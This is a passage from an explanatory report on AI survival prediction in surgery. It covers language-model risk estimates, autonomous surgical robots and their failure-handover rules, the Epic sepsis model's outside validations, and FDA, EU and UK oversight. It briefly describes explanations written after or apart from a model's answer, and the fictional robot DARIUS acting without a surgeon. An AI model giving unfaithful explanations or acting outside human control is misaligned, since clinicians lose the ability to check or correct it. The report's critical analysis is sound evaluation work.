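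Recalibration also can't separate patients with the same stated risk, so if 37% of patients share one figure, they will all have the same corrected risk. It can't remove the variation that comes from rewording the prompt either, because the correction applies to the prompt that produced the original figures. And it takes away much of the convenience of a model that needs no training, because a hospital with enough recorded deaths to recalibrate a language model could recalibrate a conventional score instead.

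### Whether the explanation reflects the figure

Language models can give reasons for a survival estimate, which Chung and colleagues consider one of the main advantages over conventional models. With some of the researchers' prompts, though, GPT-4 gave its answer before the explanation, so the explanation could not have affected the answer.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer affects the answer, but it may be one-sided and differ from one attempt to the next. Jang and colleagues show two of ten responses that gpt-oss-120b produced for the same patient. One listed only signs of deterioration and predicted death, and the other listed only signs of recovery and predicted survival. A doctor who saw only one response would have read a coherent argument, with no sign that the model could also produce the opposite one.

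Developers sometimes train a language model on explanations that were written to fit a survival estimate. *Multimodal Survival Analysis with Locally Deployable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that writes an explanation followed by a three-year survival percentage. To create its training examples, the researchers gave another language model a rounded percentage and asked it to write a matching explanation. The small model therefore learned to write its explanation before the percentage from explanations that were written after the percentage was known. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), a language model explains risks that a separate model calculated.

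The best evidence for the explanations comes from TRIAGE. Jang and colleagues deleted the measurements that its explanation cited for the predicted outcome, then ran the model again. The predictions changed far more than when they deleted the same number of measurements at random, so the cited measurements clearly mattered to the estimate. However, an explanation that lists the most important measurements would pass this test even if the model used them differently from how the explanation describes. Deleting all the evidence for one outcome also leaves the evidence for the other, which would push almost any model towards the opposite prediction. A stricter test would delete uncited measurements of equal medical importance.

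### The value of free-text notes

The strongest argument for language models is that they can read doctors' notes. These may describe frailty, a difficult previous operation or a patient's rapid decline, which are hard to capture in a score with 13 inputs. The SORT study suggested that clinicians' judgement adds useful information to a score, and notes contain some of that judgement. A general-purpose model can also produce an estimate for a rare operation with too few past cases to fit a regression, although the shortage of cases would also make the estimate hard to check.

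A model that uses clinical notes can be less independent of the surgeon's judgement than it looks. Chung and colleagues left out the anaesthetist's preoperative assessment, but other notes could still show that a surgeon expected the patient to die. A model that picks up this opinion may predict well, but a surgeon who treats its estimate as a second opinion would be counting their own pessimism twice.

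Another problem is that a model may have seen the test data in training. The licences for MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU forbid researchers to send patient records to outside AI services, so Jang and colleagues could test GPT-5.1's mortality predictions only on P12, a dataset from a public competition in 2012. Outsiders can't rule out that GPT-5.1 encountered those records or their outcomes in training. Testing on a hospital's unpublished records of recent patients would largely avoid this problem.

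### When the model changes

A validation result applies to one version of a model with one prompt and one set of settings. EuroSCORE's calibration drifted over years, but a hospital that relies on an outside language model could have poorly calibrated estimates as soon as the supplier replaces the model. The new version might be better on average and still give survival figures that are too high, and any recalibration formula fitted to the old version might make those figures less accurate.

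Jang and colleagues wanted to reproduce a method whose developers had used ChatGPT to write descriptions of medical measurements. That version of ChatGPT was no longer available, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol instead for two of the datasets. The change affected only background descriptions, but a hospital that had taken its survival estimates directly from the old version would have had to validate a different model.

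Hospitals can avoid forced changes by storing an open model and running it themselves. Those that use an outside service can keep a set of past patients with known outcomes and rerun the model on their notes whenever the version changes. This is quicker than checking for ordinary drift, which requires waiting for new patients. It is also fairly cheap, since all the experiments by Chung and colleagues cost about $6,000 in fees. But the old cases would need to stay out of the supplier's training data, and testing on them would not show whether the model still suited current patients.

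### Who has tested them, and for which treatments

University researchers have done most of this testing. Chung and colleagues, at Stanford and the University of Washington, neither built nor sold GPT-4, so they were more independent of the model than the developers at UCLA and in Seoul and Chengdu who tested their own systems. But they wrote the prompts, and Microsoft, which sells access to GPT-4, contributed computing credits. Jang and colleagues, who work at universities and at the company AITRICS, developed TRIAGE and tested it themselves. Hospitals other than the developers' own would need to repeat these tests on live patients.

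None of these studies appears to have tested estimates for the same patient under different treatments. Every patient in the Seattle study underwent the operation named in the prompt. A surgeon could use the input-changing shortcut described at the start, replacing "emergency laparotomy" with "no operation" to get a second percentage within seconds. The two estimates might be 75% and 5%, as in the opening example, but the difference could reflect who usually gets surgery as much as what surgery does for them.

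## Surgical robots: estimating the next step, not survival

Unlike the real systems described so far, research robots can perform surgery. As of late 2026, a few have carried out parts of operations on animal tissue and in live animals without a surgeon steering them. Like the fictional DARIUS, they act on their own estimates, but these are about the next movement, such as where a cut will run or whether a grasp will work. No published robot appears to estimate whether the patient will survive.

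### How much robots do by themselves

Engineers commonly grade surgical robots from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 the surgeon controls every movement. At Level 2 the robot performs a task the surgeon has chosen, and at Level 5 it performs the whole operation on its own. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0. The levels describe who is in control and don't measure accuracy, so a Level 5 robot could make worse decisions than a Level 2 one.

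The same review describes camera control as a natural place to start, because a robot can take over this routine chore without making surgical decisions. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes a robot that did this in live animals. It held the camera and followed the surgeon's instruments, and the surgeon could move it by hand at any time.

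In *ProCut* (2026), the robot also does the cutting, though only on chicken skin. A person marks the path on a camera image and pulls the skin tight. After each cut, the robot predicts the resulting line, compares it with the marked path and corrects the next cut. Researchers can check this prediction within seconds by looking at the skin, but they have to wait 30 days to check a 30-day survival estimate.

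### Eight gallbladders out of eight

SRT-H, a system from Johns Hopkins University, clips and cuts the two tubes that surgeons must sever before removing a gallbladder. Kim, Chen and colleagues (*SRT-H*, 2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which it had seen in training. It completed the procedure on all eight without human help.

The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), explains how the system corrects itself. One network gives instructions in plain language, and a second turns them into movements. If something goes wrong, the first network replaces the task instruction with a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. In some of the roughly 18,000 demonstrations in the training data, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position and then showed it how to recover.

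*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes those demonstrations. The procedure has 17 steps: grasping the gallbladder, placing three clips on each tube, cutting each tube, and moving back after every clip and cut. It starts after people have dissected the tissue to expose the tubes and ends before anyone separates the gallbladder from the liver. The researchers excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. If they chose the eight test organs in the same way, the results don't cover the patients in whom a surgeon would most fear cutting the wrong tube.

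Eight successes are also compatible with a high failure rate. By the calculation used earlier for 30 deaths in a row, the one-sided 95% limit on the robot's true failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 31%

so it could still fail in nearly one operation in three.

Longer procedures give the robot more chances to fail, as noted on the project's page. If each of the 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete 84% of procedures. To complete 95%, it would need each step to succeed 99.7% of the time. The ability to recover from a missed grasp is therefore very important.

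Even hundreds of successes would not be evidence about survival, because the trials used gallbladders on a bench rather than patients, who could bleed to death or develop an infection.

### Four live rabbits

The closest thing to a survival result comes from a later experiment in Seoul. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to remove the appendix of a live rabbit using electrosurgery, which cuts tissue with an electric current. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, and then tested the robot on four others. To their knowledge, no learned system had performed electrosurgery in a living body before, human or animal.

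The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits and was in control for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it touched any tissue, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

Three successes out of four give a 95% interval for the success rate of about 19% to 99%. Three survivors from three robotic operations are compatible with a true one-week survival rate as low as 37%. Several of the researchers work for Rosota, a company in Seoul, so the developers were testing their own robot.

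The surgeon had to specify which phase the operation was in, so Yee and colleagues don't claim full autonomy. The robot's phase detector matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time. If a robot can't reliably detect whether the next step is to lift the appendix or cut it, it has little basis for predicting what will happen to the patient afterwards.

The robot's safety checks used simpler facts and needed no estimate of the rabbit's chance of survival. The robot would stop if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 mm from the point where it entered the abdomen, and in practice the error never exceeded 0.84 mm. The current could flow only if the cutting instrument's jaws were closed, an operator had enabled the current, and other conditions were met.

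The team also found that accuracy on stored data was a poor guide to safety, since the most accurate version they tested was the least safe. In a simulator, they retrained progressively more of the robot's vision network. Its average error on recorded demonstrations fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs with a dangerous shaft error rose from 6% to 69%.

### How a robot decides to hand over control

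Some robots also estimate when they are likely to fail. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) had a robot try to pull a piece of meat into a target shape. A neural network received a 3D scan of the tissue, the target shape and the point where the robot held the tissue. It output the next movement as a change in position and a rotation. They had trained the network only on a simulated soft box.

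The researchers trained five versions of the network on the same data, each from a different random start. The robot follows the average of their five suggestions and measures how much they disagree. For position, the disagreement is

V = (1/5) Σ |pᵢ − p̄|²

where pᵢ is the movement suggested by network i and p̄ is the average. For rotation, it is the average angle between each suggestion and the combined one.

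The amount of disagreement barely distinguished manipulations that would succeed from those that would fail. The change in disagreement after the first movement worked much better:

u = V(after the first movement) − V(before it)

In successful attempts, the five networks tended to agree more once the tissue had started to move. Thompson and colleagues used 30 trials to set a threshold of −0.310 for the change in the networks' disagreement about position. The robot carries on if disagreement falls by more than 0.310; otherwise, it stops and a person finishes the task by remote control. Rotation has its own threshold, −0.487.

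A lower threshold catches more failures but also causes more needless calls for help. Thompson and colleagues count these calls as a safety risk, because a surgeon who responds to one may miss a problem with another patient.

They tested the thresholds in 20 trials on chicken and 20 on beef. Left alone, the robot would have failed in 21 of the 40:

| Handover rule | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless handovers | Successes left to the robot |
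|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Rotation | 19 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Either one | 20 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

With the position rule, the success rate rose from 47.5% to 95%. All of that gain came from the person, who took over in 23 of the 40 trials. The robot completed 15 by itself, fewer than the 19 it would have completed without the rule. The paper reports that the rule still allowed autonomous manipulation in about 78.9% of trials, but this is 15 of the 19 trials that needed no help, or 37.5% of all 40.

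The thresholds, which the team had set using chicken, also worked on beef. They were less reliable when the robot worked alongside a second, human-controlled arm. In ten trials of that task, the position rule triggered seven requests for help, though the robot needed help in only one trial. The rotation rule, which had been worse before, triggered a single request, in the trial where the robot needed help. A hospital would therefore have to retest the thresholds for each new task.

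Handing control to a human also works only if someone is ready to take it. DARIUS twice prompted for a human decision when nobody was in the room.

### From a failed grasp to a patient's chance of survival

The robot's uncertainty score, u, is not a probability, but the trial results can be used to convert it into one. Nineteen of the 23 manipulations that the position rule flagged would have failed (83%), while two of the 17 it did not flag failed (12%).

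Those percentages apply only where about half of all attempts fail. If 5% failed and the rule was equally good at telling failures from successes, only about 18% of the flagged attempts would be failures, so the score would need recalibration, as any score would.

Even a perfectly calibrated version would give only the probability that a piece of tissue misses its target shape in the next minute or so. The network has no information about the patient's age, kidneys or heart, so its output for a doubtful grasp could be the same whether the patient had a 99% chance of survival or a 20% chance.

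The two kinds of estimate do fit together. If s stands for the possible results of a step, then

P(alive at 30 days | action) = Σ P(s | action) × P(alive at 30 days | s, action)

with both factors also depending on the patient. The robot studies address the first factor, and say little about the second.

Suppose a step has a 90% chance of success, an 8% chance of a harmless failure, such as a grasp that the robot can repeat, and a 2% chance of a serious injury. The patient has a 75.5% chance of survival after either of the first two results and 50% after an injury. These invented figures give an overall estimate of

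0.98 × 75.5% + 0.02 × 50% = 75.0%

A robot that halved the risk of injury would raise this patient's survival estimate to only 75.2%. Most of the patient's risk comes from the illness, so a survival estimate can be badly wrong even if the robot's estimate of the risk at each step is exactly right. The step-level estimate matters far more once something has gone wrong, because an injury would lower this patient's survival estimate by about 25 percentage points. But bench tests on meat cannot provide the 50% figure.

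On the bench, the researchers could let the robot continue a flagged attempt without help to see whether it really failed. They could therefore compare results with and without a handover, which a surgeon can never do for the same patient.

### Predicting recovery from a surgeon's movements

Frame-to-Outcome, a system from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, does connect individual movements to what happens to patients. It analyses videos of surgeons removing the prostate with a robot they control. The outcome is recovery of erectile function a year later, not survival.

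*End to End AI System for Surgical Gesture Sequence Recognition* (Li, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recognises surgeons' short movements in video, such as peeling, spreading or cutting tissue. The 294 videos came from 23 surgeons at four centres and showed the step in which surgeons try to spare the nerves beside the prostate. Each contained about 270 movements. The researchers trained the system on 80% of the videos, used 10% for tuning and tested it on the remaining 29, where its average AUROC was 0.80.

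A second model then used the movements to predict recovery in 138 patients:

| Source of the movement data | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-to-Outcome | 79% | 67–91% |
| Human annotators | 75% | 64–86% |

Cedars-Sinai's *AI System Reads Surgical Videos to Predict Patient Recovery* says the system can match human annotations in forecasting recovery. The results are consistent with that, but the intervals are too wide to rule out either being substantially better. Accuracy is also hard to interpret by itself. If 75% of patients had the same outcome, a model that predicted it for everyone would be 75% accurate. The system may also have trained on videos of many of the 138 patients, since there were only 29 test videos. That would make its labels more like the annotators' than they would be for a new patient.

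Li and colleagues also looked for particular movements that went with good or poor recovery. Longer peeling and spreading went with good recovery, and frequent use of heat to stop bleeding went with poor recovery. They tested 2,484 features of the movements, so about 124 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance alone. Of the 50 strongest features from the system and the 50 strongest from the annotators, 25 were the same. That is good evidence that the system labels movements much as people do. It is weaker evidence that the movements matter, because both lists describe the same patients and a chance pattern would appear in both. (The paper also reverses the signs of its effect sizes between the results and the discussion, although the conclusions in words agree.)

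Larger numbers would not settle whether the movements cause the outcomes. The paper states that frequent use of heat increases the risk of poor recovery, but surgeons use more heat when there is more bleeding, and a difficult operation may damage the nerves whatever instrument they choose. In an invented example, heat makes no difference at all:

| Operation | Patients | Patients with heavy use of heat | Recovery rate, with or without heavy use |
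|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 10 | 70% |
| Difficult | 40 | 30 | 30% |

Of the 40 patients whose surgeons used a lot of heat, 16 (40%) recover, compared with 38 (63%) of the other 60. A model that learned this pattern would predict recovery better than chance, but telling surgeons to use less heat would help nobody and could do harm if it discouraged them from stopping a bleed.

Li and colleagues suggest a dashboard that would alert surgeons when their movements depart from patterns associated with good outcomes. Such an alert requires an estimate of how likely this patient is to recover if the surgeon peels, and how likely if the surgeon uses heat. Frame-to-Outcome instead estimates how often patients recovered after surgeons had chosen one or the other.

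### What it would take to connect steps to survival

The first requirement is a set of records that includes, for each operation, the patient's risk beforehand, the robot's estimate at each step, what happened at that step, and whether the patient was alive at 30 days. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) notes that researchers typically model data from one point in a patient's care at a time, and that data from surgery itself are scarce. PRIME-MoE, described earlier, meets part of this requirement by using readings taken during surgery, but its inputs don't include instrument movements.

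The number of operations needed is large but not impossible. Suppose 20% of patients die after a serious injury. Estimating that death rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 61 injured patients. If the injury happens in 2% of operations, finding that many patients takes about 3,100 operations, and more if the estimate has to vary with the patient's age and health.

Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with da Vinci robots in 2025, according to company figures cited by Yee and colleagues. The robots record their instruments' movements, and these records could show how an injury affects a patient's chances of survival, but not how often an autonomous robot would cause one, because its mistakes would differ from a surgeon's.

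A simulator can replay an operation from the same moment with a different action. It can therefore show the outcome of each action for the same simulated patient, which is impossible with a real one. But current simulators model the shape and feel of tissue. The one Yee and colleagues built has six organs with standard stiffness values, and the last event it can score is the instrument's jaws closing on tissue. It doesn't model bleeding, blood pressure or an infection five days later.

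*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes the usual way to prepare a simulated robot for real tissue, which is to randomly vary the lighting, friction and texture during training. This may help a robot grasp an unfamiliar organ, but it doesn't help predict whether the patient will live. A simulator that predicted survival would depend on its designers' assumptions about the effects of bleeding or delay, and someone would have to test those assumptions against real patients.

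Another proposal is to use models of cause and effect, which *Evolving surgical teams* predicts future surgical assistants will use to support decisions during operations. In the prostate example, such a model would include the effect of difficulty on both the use of heat and recovery, and would therefore compare only operations of similar difficulty. In the invented data, the apparent harm from heat would then disappear. The method requires a good measure of difficulty. That may be achievable, since the review lists an AI model that assesses difficulty for gallbladder operations, but anything the records omit would still bias the result, as in the liver scheme.

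Random assignment would avoid that weakness where surgeons regard two techniques as equally acceptable. Deaths are too rare in most operations to be a practical first outcome, so a trial could start by measuring bleeding or injury and use hospital records to estimate how these affect survival. Developers would have to remeasure the risk of injury whenever they retrained the robot, because a new version makes different mistakes. The effect of a given injury on a patient should change much less from one robot to the next.

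## Who must check: regulators, hospitals and outside researchers

Developers have done most of the testing of hospital prediction models. Device law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom covers some survival estimates, but it doesn't routinely require anyone outside the company to re-run a model on patient data before hospitals use it. The best-documented example of outside testing involves a non-surgical model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when researchers published results that contradicted the company's figures.

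### What outsiders found in the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

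Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and correctly left 83% of the others alone. For every 1,000 stays, that works out roughly like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 |

The model missed two-thirds of the cases, and only about one in eight of its alerts was correct. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News (2021) that the model sent alerts often but had little benefit beyond usual care.

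Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored predictions made after a clinician had already stepped in. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls billing codes an imprecise definition that means little to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well partly by detecting that suspicion, which doesn't help a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors notice.

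Several other health systems tested the Epic sepsis model and also found poor discrimination and calibration. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports one of these tests, in two county emergency departments.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic replaced the original regression with gradient-boosted trees and let each hospital refit the model to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Epic's own AUROCs, from three sites, were 0.83 to 0.86. The paper cites a video call with two people at Epic for these figures.

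To compare the four systems, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score (0–100) | Flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
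| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model beat the old one at every site, where the old one's AUROCs on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This time the results supported the company's figures. But the same score meant different things at different sites. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its cases. The evaluation excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against relying on scores from that first hour, so the model couldn't have warned anyone about these patients.

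The result also depends on what counts as a prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and researchers usually judge it by each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared that method with judging every score separately across 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the share of alerts that were right fell from 14.5% to 4%. Nurses see the scores one at a time, so the lower figures better reflect how the model performs in use. A survival model that updated every few minutes during an operation would need the same test.

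Testing the model in live use was also difficult because the definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so help create the case it had predicted. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, and the hospitals had all already used alerts from the old version. Survival models have less of this problem because an alert can affect whether a patient dies but not how the death is recorded.

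The Michigan study came three years after the first version's release, and the first published multicentre test came about four years after the second version's release. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

### When US law treats a survival estimate as a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A law of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA's current interpretation, sets them out:

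1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information about the patient or with published evidence.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

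The FDA issued its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version, which included a statement that software failed the third criterion if it gave a risk score for a specific disease or condition. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA dropped that statement but didn't say that risk scores pass. Instead, the FDA will use "enforcement discretion" for some of them, which means they remain devices but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the rules, though it can change its mind later.

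In one of its examples, the FDA applies enforcement discretion to software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant from a patient's clinical details and published evidence, provided a professional reviews the output. It does not extend that discretion to software that predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care, or to software that adds medical images, or other data without an accepted use for the purpose.

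If companies sold the systems described in earlier sections in the United States, the guidance would probably apply to them as follows:

| Software | Deciding feature | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE II, for planned surgery | Ordinary clinical facts and time to review them | Enforcement discretion |
| NELA's score, for emergency surgery | A critical decision with little time | Regulated device |
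| PRIME-MoE | Continuous readings during surgery | Regulated device |
| DARIUS | Acts without a surgeon | Regulated device |

The FDA's approach also depends on how far ahead the software predicts. The agency would use enforcement discretion for software that predicts "future cardiovascular events" but not for the same software predicting events in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody knows where the cutoff lies between the two. A 30-day survival estimate could fall on either side.

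The agency is right to worry about urgency, because people rely more on a computer's suggestion when they have no time to consider anything else, as Schnauss did in the DARIUS story. But the fourth criterion is a weak safeguard for a survival estimate even when there is plenty of time. A surgeon can read which inputs a model used and how its developers tested it, and still be unable to tell whether an estimate of 75% should have been 60%. The guidance recommends that companies describe their validation studies to users, but it doesn't require anyone else to repeat those studies.

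Some critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA's commissioner said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment before issuing it. Gonzalez and Newberger generally welcome the changes but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

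A day after the first release, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The 2017 guidance had recommended that, for higher-risk software, someone without a significant role in developing the product review the evidence. The decision-support guidance reissued on 29 January still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

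### What the FDA checks, and what happens after an update

A company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell software that is regulated as a medical device. FDA staff review the evidence the company submits and can ask for more, but no general rule requires them or an independent laboratory to run the model on patients' records.

A significant change to a device can require a new submission to the FDA. A company can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and validate them, and what effect they may have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's current guidance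 on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

This could suit survival models well. A plan could commit the company to comparing predicted and observed deaths every year and adjusting the model's intercept when they diverge. Doing so might have kept the original EuroSCORE usable for longer. But the company tests its own update, and a routine recalibration could remove warnings that were saving lives, as the UCLA team feared.

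Language models fit these rules less well because their inputs and answers are open-ended. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it proposes to weigh risk by how much the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and by how much harm an error could cause. A language model that only states a chance of survival would be low on the first scale but could be high on the second if surgeons used the figure to decide against operating.

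The paper also suggests testing such software in two stages, somewhat as medical schools test doctors. The company would first run benchmarks without patients and then confirm the results under realistic conditions. The second stage could range from a test on old patient records to a randomised trial. Shadow deployment falls between the two, with the software running on current patients while clinicians make decisions without seeing its output. This would be especially useful for survival estimates, because an estimate that no doctor sees can't change the treatment.

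National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that companies might have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product. That would address the risk of a supplier changing the model that a hospital's survival estimates depend on. None of this is policy yet. Comments were due by 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) predicts that formal guidance will follow.

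### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is stricter about decision-support software. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs treatment decisions in at least Class IIa. The software rises to Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to an operation, and to Class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A survival estimate that helps decide who gets emergency surgery seems to belong in Class III.

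All three classes need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The notified body examines the manufacturer's clinical evidence and can demand more tests, but it doesn't have to re-run the model on patient data. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients can avoid this review if it meets certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market would meet their needs.

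The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI devices that need a notified body's review. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the company measured it. The article doesn't mention calibration, so a company could try to satisfy it with an AUROC, which would leave surgeons unable to tell whether the percentages were right.

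The Act as passed in 2024 also comes closest to requiring an outside test. It gives the notified body access to the training and test data where necessary. The notified body must carry out adequate tests of its own, but only if it is dissatisfied with the company's tests. The Act doesn't require these tests to use patients from other hospitals.

These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

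### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software in the United Kingdom. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which are based on older EU directives and predate Rule 11. Under them, much decision-support software falls into Class I, so the manufacturer declares that its own product complies and no outside body reviews the evidence. For higher classes, an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, reviews the manufacturer's evidence. As in the EU, it does not have to re-run the model.

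The MHRA has said it intends to move more software into the higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes British and American regulators discussing frameworks they are still developing. For now, a company could sell a survival calculator in Great Britain with less outside review than in the EU.

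### What companies publish and what hospitals test

Regulators seldom run the models, so surgeons depend on what companies publish. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked at 521 FDA-authorised AI devices and found no published clinical validation for 43% of them (*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, 2024). Windecker and colleagues examined 903 devices (*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 2025). They found that clinical performance studies were reported for 56% of the devices at the time of approval, and that the summaries for another 24% stated that no such study had been done.

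A clinical study may have no external patients and no calibration curve, so the share of devices with published calibration is probably lower than these figures. The figures may also not be typical of survival models, because most authorised AI devices read scans.

Many hospitals do their own testing. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. These answers were self-reported, and a quick look at a few months of alerts might have counted as an evaluation.

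An editorial published with the Michigan study argued that hospitals should employ data scientists to test such models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. To test survival estimates, hospitals also need enough deaths. A hospital where 2% of surgical patients die would need 10,000 operations to reach the 200 deaths required for a calibration curve. Emergency laparotomy is deadlier but much rarer. NELA's figures come to around 15 deaths per hospital per year, so the average hospital would need about 13 years to reach 200, and the model would have drifted by then.

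A small hospital can still make cruder checks. It can run a new model for a few months without showing clinicians the estimates, to see whether inputs arrive on time, and it can compare total deaths with the predicted number. If the model predicts 15 deaths, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from about 8 to 23, so the comparison would reveal only a large error.

### Checklists for papers about models

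The TRIPOD+AI checklist helps people judge published studies of prediction models. This 2024 update of the TRIPOD reporting standard lists 27 items that researchers should report, including who the patients were and how performance was measured. Wong and colleagues used it to report the test of Epic's second version.

PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for appraising papers about prediction models. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients, inputs, outcome and analysis. A reviewer might use them to spot that a team had tested its model on patients whose data was also used to train it, or had recorded an input only after the outcome was known.

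Neither tool tests a model. A paper could complete every TRIPOD+AI item and still report a badly calibrated model. A PROBAST+AI reviewer works from the paper and would not normally see the patient records, so the reviewer could easily miss a coding error that the authors had also missed. Full reporting does make some errors visible, such as the impossible Brier score in the UCLA paper.

### The case for independent laboratories

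If most hospitals can't test a survival model properly and regulators don't, outside laboratories could test it for all of them. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a network of public-private laboratories that would test health AI against shared standards. For a product running in 731 hospitals, a few large tests would cost far less than 731 small ones, and each large test would include enough deaths to draw a calibration curve.

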